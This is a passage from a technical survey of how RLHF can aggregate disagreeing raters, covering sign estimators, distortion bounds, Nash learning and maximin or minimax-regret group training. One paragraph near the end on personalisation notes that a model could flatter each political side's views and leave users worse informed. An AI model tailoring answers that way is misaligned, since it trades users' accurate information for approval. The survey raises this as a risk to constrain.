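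To see why, write a rater's gap as *m* + *e*, where *m* is the average gap and *e* is the rater's deviation from it, with η absorbed into both. The rater picks the first response with probability σ(*m* + *e*). Each rater with deviation *e* has a counterpart with deviation −*e*. If *m* is zero, their probabilities are σ(*e*) and σ(−*e*), which add up to 1, so the first response wins half of the comparisons. Raising *m* raises every rater's probability, so the win rate is above one half when *m* is positive and below it when *m* is negative.

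The sign estimator applies this result by replacing the logistic loss with a classification loss. A comparison adds 1 to the loss if the fitted scores contradict the rater's pick and 0 if they agree with it, however far apart the scores are. The scores that minimise the loss therefore agree with as many picks as possible. Under symmetry, the true averages agree with the majority on every pair, so no other ranking can agree with more picks.

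This can correct the pooled reward model's habit of giving less weight to raters with firm preferences. Suppose half of the raters give accuracy a weight of 2 and length a weight of −1, while the other half give them 0 and 1. The average weights are 1 for accuracy and 0 for length. If the features of the pairs vary normally with a standard deviation of 1, the pooled fit counts each rater in the first half at 0.141 and each rater in the second half at 0.207. Its weights for accuracy and length are then in the ratio 1 to 0.23, so it rewards padding. A response that is more accurate than another by *a* and longer by *b* wins most comparisons if σ(2*a* − *b*) + σ(*b*) exceeds 1, which happens exactly when *a* is positive. Length does not affect which response wins the majority, consistent with its average weight of 0.

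The classification loss is hard to minimise because it is a step function. A small change in the model usually leaves the loss unchanged, so training has no direction to follow. Aouad and colleagues replace the step with a steep S-shaped curve and make it steeper as training goes on. They can't use the standard smooth substitute, because that would be the logistic loss again.

The loss also doesn't determine how far apart the scores should be. This hardly matters if utility is a weighted sum of features, because the fitted weights are correct up to a common multiple and the developer can adjust λ, which sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. With other forms of utility, the scores could rank every response correctly and still give the wrong mixture of responses under a KL constraint.

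The estimator also converges slowly. The angle between the estimated weights and the true average weights shrinks as *n*^(−1/3), where *n* is the number of comparisons, so halving it takes eight times as much data instead of the usual four. Rotating the weights by a small angle α reverses the order of only about a share α of pairs. These pairs have nearly equal averages and slim majorities, so the expected loss changes by only about α². The noise in that change comes from comparisons of the same pairs and is about √(α/*n*). An error is therefore hard to detect until α² exceeds √(α/*n*), which happens at about α = *n*^(−1/3).

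Earlier methods of similar generality converged at rates closer to *n*^(−1/*d*) for *d* features, which is too slow to be useful when *d* is in the thousands. But the constant in the new bound could be very large, because it depends on how often raters see pairs that are nearly alike in every feature.

### The digital-twin experiment

Aouad and colleagues tested the estimator on 200 "digital twins", each made by prompting the language model GPT-4o-mini with a summary of one American's answers to about 500 survey questions. For 43,834 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data, each twin gave its probability of preferring one answer to the other. The researchers fitted a weighted sum of 2,880 features to each twin's probabilities and treated the average of the 200 sets of weights as the truth. They then trained on simulated picks.

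With 200,000 comparisons, the sign estimator reduced the angular error from about 63° to 41° and the share of pairs put in the wrong order from 12% to 8%. Aouad and colleagues describe the second reduction as about 40%, but it is 29% by their detailed figures of 11.6% and 8.2%. If responses varied equally in every direction, an error of 63° would put 35% of pairs in the wrong order, so much of the error must lie in directions where responses hardly differ. When the researchers raised the variance of the twins' tastes twelvefold, the sign estimator got 11% of pairs wrong and the pooled model got 18% wrong.

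They also tried an algorithm that uses the raters' identities to sort them into clusters. With two clusters, it did better than the pooled model but worse than the sign estimator. It did worse still with three or five.

The researchers didn't make the twins' tastes symmetric, so the estimator can tolerate some asymmetry. But the twins disagreed only mildly, perhaps partly because the same language model simulated all of them. Two randomly chosen twins differed by an average of ten percentage points in their probability of preferring an answer.

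In later work, Aouad and colleagues added real human-feedback datasets and found that the sign estimator predicted preferences more accurately than the standard method and several methods that model groups of users. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the estimator finds the highest average utility. The classification loss counts wrong predictions, so minimising it should produce good predictions, and nobody knows real raters' true average utilities.

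### When a minority cares more

The running example violates the assumption. Group A, the majority, values S 0.05 more than T, while group B values T 0.20 more than S, so T has the higher average. But if raters always pick the response they value more, S wins 60% of the comparisons and the sign estimator ranks it first, just as the pooled model does. As before, T comes first only if η is below about 32.

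Symmetry fails whenever two groups of unequal size differ over a pair of responses, because the smaller group lies further from the average and no group lies equally far on the other side. The sign estimator fails on Aouad and colleagues' own example, with utilities of +1 and −4, because a majority still prefers the option that is worse on average. When there are only two responses to rank, the sign estimator and the pooled model always rank them the same way.

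A developer can partly test for symmetry by checking whether majority preferences form a cycle. Under symmetry they can't, because the majority ranks responses by average utility. In the earlier example with 23 voters, A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, so those voters' utilities can't have been symmetric. The absence of a cycle proves little, however, since the running example has none even though its utilities aren't symmetric. Symmetry seems most plausible when people differ in many small ways, and least plausible when a few have a special stake, like the students who need to hear about Pell Grants.

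### A bound on the loss

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume only that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that every rater follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same η, so tastes can vary in any way within those limits. They judge a method by its distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves with unlimited comparisons. A method with a distortion of 2 always achieves at least half of the highest possible average utility.

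Their bounds come from drawing two straight lines around the logistic curve. Let *u* and *v* be the utilities of responses *y* and *z* to one rater. As the gap *u* − *v* rises from 0 to 1, the probability of picking *y* rises from ½ to σ(η), along a curve that flattens as it goes. The curve lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope η/4, and above the straight line between its endpoints, which has slope *c* = σ(η) − ½. For negative gaps the two lines change places. Either way,

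P(rater picks *y* over *z*) − ½ ≤ (η/4) · *u* − *c* · *v*

The right-hand side is linear in the utilities, so averaging over raters replaces *u* and *v* with the average utilities *W*(*y*) and *W*(*z*):

P(*y* beats *z*) − ½ ≤ (η/4) · *W*(*y*) − *c* · *W*(*z*)

If *y* wins at least half of its comparisons with *z*, the left-hand side is zero or more. Rearranging then shows that *W*(*z*) is at most *F* times *W*(*y*), where

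*F* = (η/4) / *c* = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

This factor, *F*, measures how far the logistic curve is from a straight line. It is about 1.08 at η = 1 and 2.53 at η = 5, and is close to η/2 when η is large. If raters pick a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time, then η is 4.6 and *F* is 2.34, which Gölz and colleagues call quite reasonable for a worst case. However, this guarantees only 43% of the achievable average welfare, which might not satisfy a developer.

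No method can guarantee a smaller factor when each rater makes one comparison and there are many possible responses. Suppose η = 5 and 2.5% of raters value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and the others at 0.01. The group sizes are chosen so that every response wins half of its comparisons with every other. A method therefore can only guess which response is special. But the special response has an average utility of 0.0247, compared with 0.0098 for the others, a ratio of 2.53. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, show that the limit remains even if the developer chooses each pair based on earlier answers.

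A developer who has several comparisons from each rater might overcome the limit, because the special response's few supporters would choose it repeatedly. But the developer would need a method that can favour a response even when it loses to every other, and most voting rules don't allow this.

### Nash learning from human feedback

The inequality above implies that a response that wins at least half of its comparisons with every other response is within a factor *F* of the best. But such a response may not exist, because majority preferences can form a cycle. A policy that chooses among responses at random, with suitable probabilities, can solve this problem. Germain Kreweras proposed the idea for elections, and Peter Fishburn developed it in the 1980s under the name "maximal lotteries".

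The maximal lottery is a policy that wins at least half the time, on average, against every rival when each policy writes a response and a random rater picks the winner. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a policy exists, because two players choosing policies for this contest have the same options and neither can have an advantage when both play as well as possible. Among the 23 voters, A beat B by 1 vote, B beat C by 3 and C beat A by 7. The maximal lottery gives each option a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. A gets 27%, B gets 64%, and C, which a pooled reward model ranks first, gets 9%.

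Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed, applies the idea to language models. The developer trains a model to predict which of two responses a rater would pick, without scoring either response separately. The developer then trains the policy against versions of itself until no rival policy could beat it more than half the time. A KL constraint keeps both policies close to the reference model.

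Gölz and colleagues prove that this method's distortion is exactly *F*, the lowest possible. The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons against every allowed policy, including the one with the highest average utility, so the inequality applies to that pair. This proof holds for any KL limit, and for any other constraint under which mixing two allowed policies gives another allowed policy.

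The result also doesn't depend on how often each pair appears in the data, as long as every pair appears. In an earlier example from Shirali and colleagues, raising the third response's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reversed the pooled ranking of the other two. Nash learning would choose the second response at either share because it narrowly beats both others, and that response has the highest average utility. Such sensitivity of pooled rankings to sampling may be fairly common. Shirali and colleagues estimated utilities for 1,519 questions from Pew surveys and found that changing the sampling could alter the Borda ranking in 306 of them and the top answer in 136.

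The guarantee covers only the worst case, and the pooled model sometimes does better than Nash learning. Suppose group B in the running example valued T at 0.40, which would make it their second choice. If raters always pick the response they value more, the pooled model chooses T, with an average utility of 0.73. Nash learning without a KL constraint chooses S, with an average of 0.60, because 60% of raters prefer S to everything else.

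Halpern and colleagues note that adding a response almost identical to an existing one can change a maximal lottery, although exact duplicates don't affect it.

### How much pooled reward learning can lose

The pooled model ranks responses by Borda score, so it compares its top response with the best one only through how each fares against a randomly drawn response. The curve's departure from a straight line therefore enters the bound twice. The top response wins at least half of its comparisons with a random alternative, so the average utility of the alternatives is at most *F* times its own. Applying the two straight lines again to the Borda scores of the top response and the best one gives a distortion of at most *F*², or 6.4 at η = 5. Gölz and colleagues also show that for sharp choices the distortion can be at least about η, twice that of Nash learning.

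These bounds hold when the policy can move freely and the developer draws the two responses in each pair independently. A KL constraint can make the outcome far worse. Suppose η = 10 and nearly all raters value response R at 1, P at 0.1 and Q at 0, while the other 0.02% value Q at 1 and both P and R at 0. Suppose also that R appears 30,000 times as often as P or Q in the data, so that almost every comparison involving P or Q is against R. P beats R in about 2.2 of every 10,000 comparisons between them, and Q beats R in about 2.5 because a few raters strongly prefer it. The pooled model therefore scores Q above P, although P wins 73% of their direct comparisons.

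This does no harm if the policy can write R. But suppose the reference model writes P and Q equally often, and R so rarely that the KL constraint prevents the policy from writing it. The trained policy then moves to Q, whose average utility is about a five-hundredth of P's. Gölz and colleagues prove that losses of this kind can grow exponentially with η. Nash learning would compare P with Q directly and choose P.

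In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues attribute the exponential loss to the mismatch between the responses in the data and those the reference model generates. If the developer caps the rewards, distortion in a representative case is roughly η times the largest log ratio between a response's probability in the data and its probability under the reference model. When these probabilities match, distortion is proportional to η, as for Nash learning, though with a larger constant. Developers who collect comparisons of their own model's responses should be near this better case, but those who reuse old comparisons, or comparisons of other models' responses, may not be.

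Gölz and colleagues also prove that the loss has no upper limit, whatever the value of η, if the developer doesn't draw the two responses in a pair independently. Suppose raters almost always compare neighbours in a long chain of responses, and each response narrowly beats the next although its average utility is slightly lower. The pooled model then ranks the first response highest. But average utility grows by a small proportion at each step along the chain, and this growth compounds, so the first response may have only a tiny fraction of the last one's average utility. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users compare answers from anonymous models, fits the same kind of scores and pairs new and highly ranked models more often. Gölz and colleagues warn that its top-ranked model may therefore not be the most useful on average.

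### Ratio or difference

Distortion is a ratio, while regret, the measure used in treatment choice, is a difference, so their worst cases can differ. In the example that shows *F* to be unavoidable, the method achieves an average of 0.0098 instead of 0.0247. The ratio is 2.53, but the regret is only 0.015. A policy that achieves 0.60 instead of 0.90 has a ratio of just 1.5 but a regret of 0.30. The second case matters more to a developer who maximises average utility over many prompts, because regrets, unlike ratios, add up across prompts.

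Ratios also need a meaningful zero. If every utility in the first case were 0.5 higher, the ratio would fall from 2.53 to 1.03, although nobody's comparisons or losses would change. Regret doesn't depend on where zero is, though unlike a ratio it depends on the unit. A ratio makes sense if utility is something like the chance that an answer solves the user's problem, which can't be negative. Reward scores have no natural zero, which favours using regret.

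We can calculate regret from the same curve. In the table below, we assume two responses, a developer who knows η and the exact win rate, and utilities between 0 and 1.

| η | Chance of picking a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper bound for the pooled model | Largest possible average gap if two responses tie | Win rate that guarantees a higher average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
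| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 | 0.02 | 50.5% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.53 | 6.42 | 0.21 | 63% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 25.0 | 0.32 | 74% |

As η grows, distortion increases without limit, but the largest possible gap in average welfare between tied responses never exceeds 0.5. At η = 5, for example, two responses could tie if 58% of raters value the first 0.35 more and 42% value the second 1.00 more.

The choice of measure can also change the decision. Suppose *y* wins 55% of its comparisons with *z* at η = 5. Its average utility could be anywhere from 0.13 lower to 0.29 higher than *z*'s. Nash learning always outputs *y*, so its maximum regret is 0.13. Outputting *y* 69% of the time and *z* otherwise reduces the maximum regret to 0.09. Minimising maximum regret can therefore require randomising, as in the earlier results on ambiguous trials.

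Brodkey and colleagues show that the regret of a Nash-type policy is at most (*F* − 1) times the amount by which average utility would rise if everyone could have their favourite response instead of sharing the best policy. In the running example, average utility would be 0.80 if everyone had their favourite, and T gives 0.65. At η = 5, the bound guarantees an average of 0.65 − 1.53 × 0.15 = 0.42, while the ratio alone guarantees only 0.26. Nash learning actually chooses T at this η, so its regret is zero. The bound is most useful where people largely agree.

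### What a little information about raters adds

A developer who can link just two comparisons by the same rater can improve on the pooled fit. Shirali and colleagues start from an approximation to the win rate when gaps vary between raters:

win rate ≈ σ(*m*) + ½ · σ″(*m*) · *V*

Here *m* is the average gap, *V* is the variance of the gaps and σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic curve. The usual fit leaves out the second term. To estimate *V*, the developer trains a model on linked comparisons to predict how often the same rater would pick the same response twice, which shows how much tastes vary.

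In the example with utilities of +1 and −4, the average gap is −0.5 and the option wins 52% of comparisons. Without the correction, the formula predicts a win rate of 38% at that gap, so fitting it to the comparisons gives a different gap. With the correction it predicts 43%, which is still well below 52%. The estimate of *V* is too low in this case because raters with very strong preferences already choose almost the same way every time. This may partly explain why Shirali and colleagues got better results in a simulation when they made the correction stronger than the theory suggests.

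An exact solution is possible with much richer data. Suppose the population consists of equally common types, and one rater of each type judges every pair. The odds that a single rater picks *y* over *z* are the exponential of that rater's gap. The odds that all the raters pick *y*, rather than all picking *z*, are the product of the individual odds, which is the exponential of the sum of the gaps. A developer can therefore recover the average gap by keeping only the unanimous panels.

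Suppose each panel has three raters from group A and two from group B, with η = 50. S beats T in 55% of individual comparisons, so both the sign estimator and Nash learning would choose S over T. Almost all unanimous panels choose T, which is correct. But only about one panel in 2,300 is unanimous, and the developer has to discard the rest.

Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable for direct methods such as DPO, which skip the reward model. Their theorem covers losses that depend on the responses only through the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give them. With more than three types, any such loss that finds the best policy given unlimited data must ignore every panel that disagrees.

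An experiment with Llama-3-8B, an open language model, used three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively. Training on unanimous labels raised agreement with the true average from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO and from 89.6% to 93.9% for a reward model. The experiment drew new labels for each pair until all three types agreed, so these figures don't account for the labels it discarded.

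They suggest getting round the problem by training a reward model for each type, averaging the scores, relabelling the comparisons with that average and then applying DPO or any other direct method. This uses all the data, but the developer has to train a separate reward model for each type and know which raters belong to which type. The average still depends on how the developer sets each type's unit of utility.

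## Protecting groups of raters: worst-off group, largest regret, or a guarantee for each

A policy with the highest average utility can still serve a minority badly. A developer who knows or can estimate which group each rater belongs to may want to protect the groups separately. Maximin maximizes the utility of the worst-off group. Minimax regret over groups minimizes the largest gap between a group's utility and the utility its favourite policy would give it. If the model can answer different users differently, the developer can aim to bring every group close to the utility it would get from its favourite policy.

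### Groups and states

Minimax regret over groups uses the same calculation as minimax regret over states, the criterion from treatment choice. In both cases the planner picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. But only one state is true, so only one of the chosen option's regrets occurs, whereas all the groups exist at once and every group experiences its own regret.

The two criteria therefore need different justifications. A planner leaves out the probabilities of the states because nobody knows them, whereas a developer often knows the group sizes, such as that group A is 60% of people, and leaves them out on purpose. Leaving them out requires a moral argument, for example that no group should have to give up much more than another for the sake of a shared answer.

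Most developers face both problems, since groups disagree and the data on each are limited. As Yata sets out the criterion over states, the planner averages regret over samples and then looks for the worst state. A combined criterion would choose the training procedure that minimises

max over possible truths of E[ max over groups of (utility of the group's best policy − utility of the policy chosen) ]

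where E is the average over samples. The position of E matters. Suppose that, depending on the sample, a procedure settles on S half the time and V half the time in the running example. On average over samples, group A loses 0.30 and group B loses 0.25. But whichever response the procedure picks, one group loses at least 0.50, and the average of the largest loss is 0.55. A developer who will release one model should probably care about the 0.55.

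To apply the formula, the developer needs to know each rater's group and have a set of credible utilities for every group, measured in a common unit. Zhong and colleagues proved bounds for the worst-off party that do something similar for maximin, but only if rewards are linear in known features. The training methods described below deal with disagreement between groups but mostly treat the estimated utilities as exact.

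### The running example

Group A's favourite response is worth 1.00 to it and group B's is worth 0.50.

| Response | Lower of the two utilities | Regret of group A | Regret of group B | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| T | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| U | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.15 | **0.25** |
| V | **0.40** | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

Maximin picks V and minimax regret picks U. If the policy may randomise, it can lower the largest regret by writing T with probability 2/7 and U with probability 5/7, which gives both groups a regret of about 0.193. The maximin lottery, from the section on welfare functions, writes U 20% of the time and V 80%, and gives both groups an expected utility of 0.47.

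These lotteries imply distributional weights. The minimax-regret lottery between T and U can maximise a weighted sum only if the two responses tie, which happens when a member of group B counts twice as much as a member of group A. For the maximin lottery between U and V, the tie requires a weight of 3.5. Neither lottery depends on the sizes of the groups, so the implied weight on each member of a group rises as the group gets smaller. If group B were 4% of people instead of 40%, the weights would be 32 for minimax regret and 56 for maximin.

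Some people will see ignoring group size as the point of the rule. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) shows that training on average performance can neglect any set of preferences that makes up less than half of the total. But ignoring size also gives tiny groups great power. Suppose 1% of people value V at 1 and everything else at 0. S, T and U then each have a largest regret of 1, so minimax regret switches to V, and 60% of people lose 0.35 each compared with U.

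A developer can limit this by setting a minimum utility for each group and maximising the average subject to those floors. With floors of 0.70 for group A and 0.30 for group B, U is the only single response that qualifies. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) studies how to spend a limited feedback budget, and proves that if the floors are jointly achievable, there are group weights for which a best allocation meets every floor. In the example, any weight on group B between 2 and 3.5 selects U. The developer must also state how much utility is enough for each group, which neither minimax rule requires.

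The choice between maximin and minimax regret depends partly on why a group is badly off. Suppose a model writes poorly in some language, so that speakers of that language get 0.15 from the current policy and could get at most 0.25 from any other. Their regret is only 0.10, so minimax regret would prioritize groups with larger regret. Maximin would prioritize the speakers, almost regardless of how much everyone else loses. Neither rule helps them much, because they need a model that is better at their language.

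### Dependence on the menu

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret, although the two rules coincide only in special cases. Changes to the problem also affect the two rules differently.

| Change to the running example | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | V | U |
| Remove V | U | T |
| Add W, worth 1.50 to group A and −0.10 to group B | V | S |
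| Halve all of group B's utilities | V | T |
| Add 0.50 to all of group B's utilities | U | U |

Minimax regret would never choose V, whose largest regret is 0.60. But V affects the choice because it is group B's best response, and group B's regret is measured against it. If V is removed, group B's best response is U, worth 0.35, so its regret from T falls from 0.30 to 0.15 and T becomes the choice. In the lottery, the probability of T rises from 2/7 to 5/7.

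Adding W has a stranger effect, because it makes the rule choose S, the worst of the original four responses for group B. Group A likes W so much that it now has a large regret under every other response, and choosing S limits that regret. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that any option that is best in at least one scenario can be made the minimax-regret choice by adding a suitable new option. The paper also shows that every rule based on regrets has some such defect, unless it reduces to minimising expected cost under fixed probabilities. For groups, that would mean going back to a weighted sum.

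In reply to Chernoff's version of the objection, Manski argues that independence of irrelevant alternatives isn't a virtue in itself. If the criterion doesn't lead the planner to choose a dominated option, inconsistent choices between menus do no obvious harm. This argument is more persuasive for a planner with a fixed list of treatments than for a developer whose list changes with every batch of samples.

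A more specific defence of minimax regret is that few added options can change its choice. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) includes a weaker axiom, satisfied by minimax regret, under which adding options that are never strictly the best in any state doesn't change the choice among the others. When the states are groups, a developer can add any number of mediocre responses, or copies of existing ones, without affecting any group's regret. Only a response that becomes some group's new favourite can affect it. Borda scores can change with any addition, because each response is compared with every other response in the sample.

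A developer can also store utilities and recompute regrets whenever the menu changes. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) takes this approach to allocating donor hearts, on the grounds that a good estimate of a person's utilities carries over to a new set of policies, while a bound on regret generally doesn't.

In language-model training, the KL constraint largely determines the menu. Suppose the reference model writes the four responses equally often and each group's benchmark is the policy that is best for it at λ = 1. The benchmarks are then 0.83 for group A and 0.30 for group B, instead of 1.00 and 0.50. The developer's choices of λ and of which responses to forbid therefore both affect each group's regret. The developer should remove V before calculating anyone's regret if it breaks a safety rule, because group B then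 has no claim to it, but should keep V if it is merely unpopular with the majority.

### Dependence on units

Halving group B's utilities halves its regrets, and minimax regret then picks T instead of U. As before, we can't tell from comparisons which unit is right. Maximin still picks V, but doubling group B's utilities would make it pick U.

Moving the zero point of one group's utility scale can change the maximin choice but not the minimax regret choice. For example, adding 0.50 to all of group B's utilities leaves every regret unchanged, but it raises the lower of the two groups' utilities under U from 0.35 to 0.75, so maximin switches from V to U. This favours minimax regret when the utilities come from fitted reward scores, which have no natural zero.

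Dividing each group's regret by its range of utilities removes the dependence on units. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) uses a similar measure, the largest regret divided by the largest range. In the running example, group A's range is 0.60 and group B's is 0.50. U's largest regret is then the smallest, at 42% of group A's range, and would remain so if group B's utilities were halved. Scaling each group's worst response to 0 and its best to 1 also makes maximin and minimax regret identical, because every group's benchmark is then 1. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed the resulting rule in bargaining theory in 1975, as an alternative to maximising the Nash product. They deliberately gave up independence of irrelevant alternatives to guarantee that a party doesn't lose when its opportunities improve.

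But as noted earlier, scaling makes the ranges depend on the menu, so removing V still changes the choice to T, and a group that barely cares counts as much as any other. A cautious developer could instead take the worst case over all plausible units. If group B's true utilities might be anywhere from half to the full values in the example, the largest regret is 0.30 for T and 0.25 for U, so the developer chooses U. Uncertainty about how much a group cares then favours that group, because its regret is largest at the top of the range.

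### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) brought maximin into language-model training. The method assigns each rater to the reward model that best explains the rater's choices, refits each reward model on the raters assigned to it, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. At each step of policy training, it then finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy to raise that group's reward, with the usual KL penalty.

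Chakraborty and colleagues motivate the method with the "alignment gap", which is how much worse a group does under the pooled policy than under a policy trained for that group alone. Apart from the KL penalty, this is the group's regret. They prove a lower bound on the gap that rises as the group gets smaller or its tastes more distinctive. However, the algorithm maximises the lowest reward rather than minimising the largest gap, so its result depends on where each reward model's zero is set, which is arbitrary.

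In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated raters liked positive film reviews and 20% liked short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. A review can easily be both, so neither group had to give anything up to satisfy the other. In a larger test, GPT-4 simulated two groups of raters with different tastes. As the ratio of majority to minority raters rose from 1:1 to 10:1, a pooled reward model's accuracy on the minority fell from 70% to 42%, which is worse than guessing.

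For one pair of groups, the MaxMin policy beat the base model in 57.5% of comparisons by one group's standards and 60.0% by the other's. A pooled policy trained on raters split 10:1 between the groups scored 55.1% and 45.1%. The pooled policy trained at 1:1 is a fairer comparison, because MaxMin-RLHF also learned from evenly split raters, and it scored 56.0% and 52.0%. With 50 test prompts, each rate has a standard error of about seven points. The MaxMin policy had a higher average across all three pairs of groups, which is stronger evidence of an advantage than any single result.

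*MPO* (2025) criticises the method as unstable and computationally demanding, because it balances competing objectives and needs several reward models as well as reinforcement learning. The running example illustrates the instability. An update for group B moves the policy towards V, which soon makes group A the worse-off group, and an update for group A then moves the policy back towards S. With small steps the policy may settle near a compromise, but with large steps it can keep overshooting.

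Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoid separate reward models by building on DPO. (Their abbreviation, GRPO, usually refers to an unrelated algorithm.) They calculate the DPO loss for each group and minimise the largest. The algorithm multiplies each group's weight by the exponential of the group's loss, corrected for how much data the group supplied. It then rescales the weights to add up to one and uses them in the next policy update, so groups whose losses stay high gain influence.

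Because the prompt includes the user's group, the model can answer each group differently, and the groups compete only for the model's limited capacity and training. Accordingly, Ramesh and colleagues report that their method helps little when the groups have similar amounts of data and are about equally hard to learn. In a two-billion-parameter model tested on survey questions from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, the method reduced the worst group's loss and narrowed the gap between groups. They also describe a version that blends the worst group's loss with the average loss, for developers who find the pure worst case too conservative.

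A high loss doesn't always mean that the model fits a group badly, though. Suppose the model predicts that both of two groups will pick one response 60% of the time. If the first group does pick it 60% of the time, its loss on that pair is 0.67, which is the lowest possible. If the second group picks it 95% of the time, its loss is 0.53, although it could be 0.20. The algorithm would give more weight to the first group, which the model already fits perfectly. Brodkey and colleagues point out more generally that this kind of training controls the largest loss, not how far each group's loss is above its own minimum. Subtracting the minimum would turn the loss into a form of regret, but the developer would have to estimate that minimum for every group.

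### Estimating the groups and their regrets

Chidambaram and colleagues combine unlabelled groups with a regret criterion. Their first algorithm, EM-DPO, assumes that raters belong to a fixed number of hidden types and trains a policy for each. It alternates between two steps, the first of which estimates the probability that rater *i* is of type *k*:

γᵢₖ = *s*ₖ · Πⱼ Pₖ(choice *j*) / Σₗ *s*ₗ · Πⱼ Pₗ(choice *j*)

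Here *s*ₖ is the estimated share of raters who are of type *k*, and Pₖ(choice *j*) is the probability, according to type *k*'s current policy, that a rater of that type would make rater *i*'s *j*-th choice. The other step trains each type's policy on all the comparisons, weighting rater *i*'s by γᵢₖ, and sets the new *s*ₖ to the average of γᵢₖ over raters.

Suppose there are two equally common types of rater, and each of a rater's choices has probability 0.8 under one type and 0.5 under the other. After one choice, the rater has a 62% probability of belonging to the better-fitting type. This rises to 80% after three choices and 99% after ten. MaxMin-RLHF would assign the rater wholly to that type after one choice, so EM-DPO makes better use of raters who have made few choices.

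The next algorithm, minimax regret aggregation, turns the policies into one. It needs no reward model, because under the KL constraint a type's reward for a response equals λ · log(πₖ/π_ref) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, where πₖ is the best policy for type *k*. The constant cancels out of the regret:

*R*ₖ(π) = E[λ · log(πₖ/π_ref)] under πₖ − E[λ · log(πₖ/π_ref)] under π

Minimising the largest regret exactly would require the algorithm to generate new text from the policy at every step. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore use a cheaper approximation:

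1. Give every type the same weight *w*ₖ.
2. Weight each rater by Σ *w*ₖγᵢₖ and run DPO on the weighted comparisons for 250 batches.
3. Generate responses and calculate each type's regret.
4. Raise the weights of types with large regrets, using the factor exp(0.01 · *R*ₖ).
5. Return to step 2, for 20 rounds in all.

If the factors accumulate from round to round, as in the standard version of this update, a type whose regret stays at 3 ends up with about 1.8 times the weight of a type with no regret, so the reweighting is mild.

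They tested the method on two simulated populations. In the first, each person answered 32 opinion questions, with answers in the same proportions as those of survey respondents from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. The second was the personality population from the section on collecting feedback. EM-DPO used four types for both. The table gives each type's regret, with the largest for each population in bold.

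| Population and type | Minimax regret aggregation | Ordinary DPO | One type's policy, picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions, type 1 | 0 | 0.78 | 2.84 |
| Opinions, type 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.61 |
| Opinions, type 3 | **1.73** | **3.18** | **3.54** |
| Opinions, type 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Personality, type 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.98 |
| Personality, type 2 | **3.44** | **4.14** | **6.26** |
| Personality, type 3 | 0 | 0 | 4.44 |
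| Personality, type 4 | 1.74 | 1.46 | 4.80 |

The largest regret is 46% lower than under ordinary DPO on the opinion data and 17% lower on the personality data, where another type's regret rises from 1.46 to 1.74.

The types in these regrets are the clusters that EM-DPO found, and the benchmarks are the policies it fitted to them. If it merged two real groups, the table would not show any conflict between them. The personality population was built with three types, so at least one of the four estimated types doesn't correspond to a real one. A regret of zero means that the final policy scored at least as well for a type as the policy fitted to it, not that the type got its ideal policy. The final policy may achieve this by moving further from the reference model. The simulations recorded every rater's true type, so a more convincing test would have calculated regret for the true types. The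 regrets also follow the usual convention about units, so a type that chooses twice as sharply has twice the regret.

A simpler variant skips the last round of training and just finds the best mixture of the types' policies. It calculates each policy's regret for each type and solves the resulting game. This is fast and guaranteed to converge, but a mixture of favourites can miss compromises. In the running example, if each group's policy wrote only that group's favourite, the best mixture of S and V would have a largest regret of 0.27. Writing U would have a smaller largest regret, but neither policy would ever produce it.

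### Different responses for different users

No single policy in the running example gets the largest regret below 0.193. If the model writes S for group A and V for group B, both regrets are zero and average utility is 0.80, compared with 0.65 for the best shared response. In treatment choice, this is a treatment rule that uses covariates. Manski notes that regret remains well defined when the planner can vary treatment by patients' observable differences, so the same criterion applies.

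The benefit depends on how well the model can tell the groups apart. If it identifies a user's group correctly 90% of the time, and writes S for apparent members of group A and V for apparent members of group B, the average is 0.74. At 70% accuracy the same rule gives 0.63, which is worse than writing T for everyone. The model should then differentiate less, writing T for one group and U for the other, but that gives only 0.656. A weak signal such as a user's country may therefore not justify much personalisation, while a stated preference for blunt comments would.

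Readers on both sides of a political dispute may prefer answers that flatter their side. Personalisation would then reduce every group's regret to zero but leave everyone worse informed. As with average welfare, the developer would have to impose accuracy as a separate constraint. Guessing a user's group from indirect evidence also raises problems of privacy and stereotyping, which asking the user avoids.

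The minimax criterion is too weak when the model can personalise. *Which Preferences to Train On?* considers a model that takes a user's preferences as an input. If the model comes within some distance of the best possible result for every preference, then its worst case is within that distance of the minimax solution. The reverse doesn't hold. If one group must lose 0.25 whatever the developer does, a policy under which every other group needlessly loses 0.24 still achieves the minimax regret.

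### A guarantee for each group

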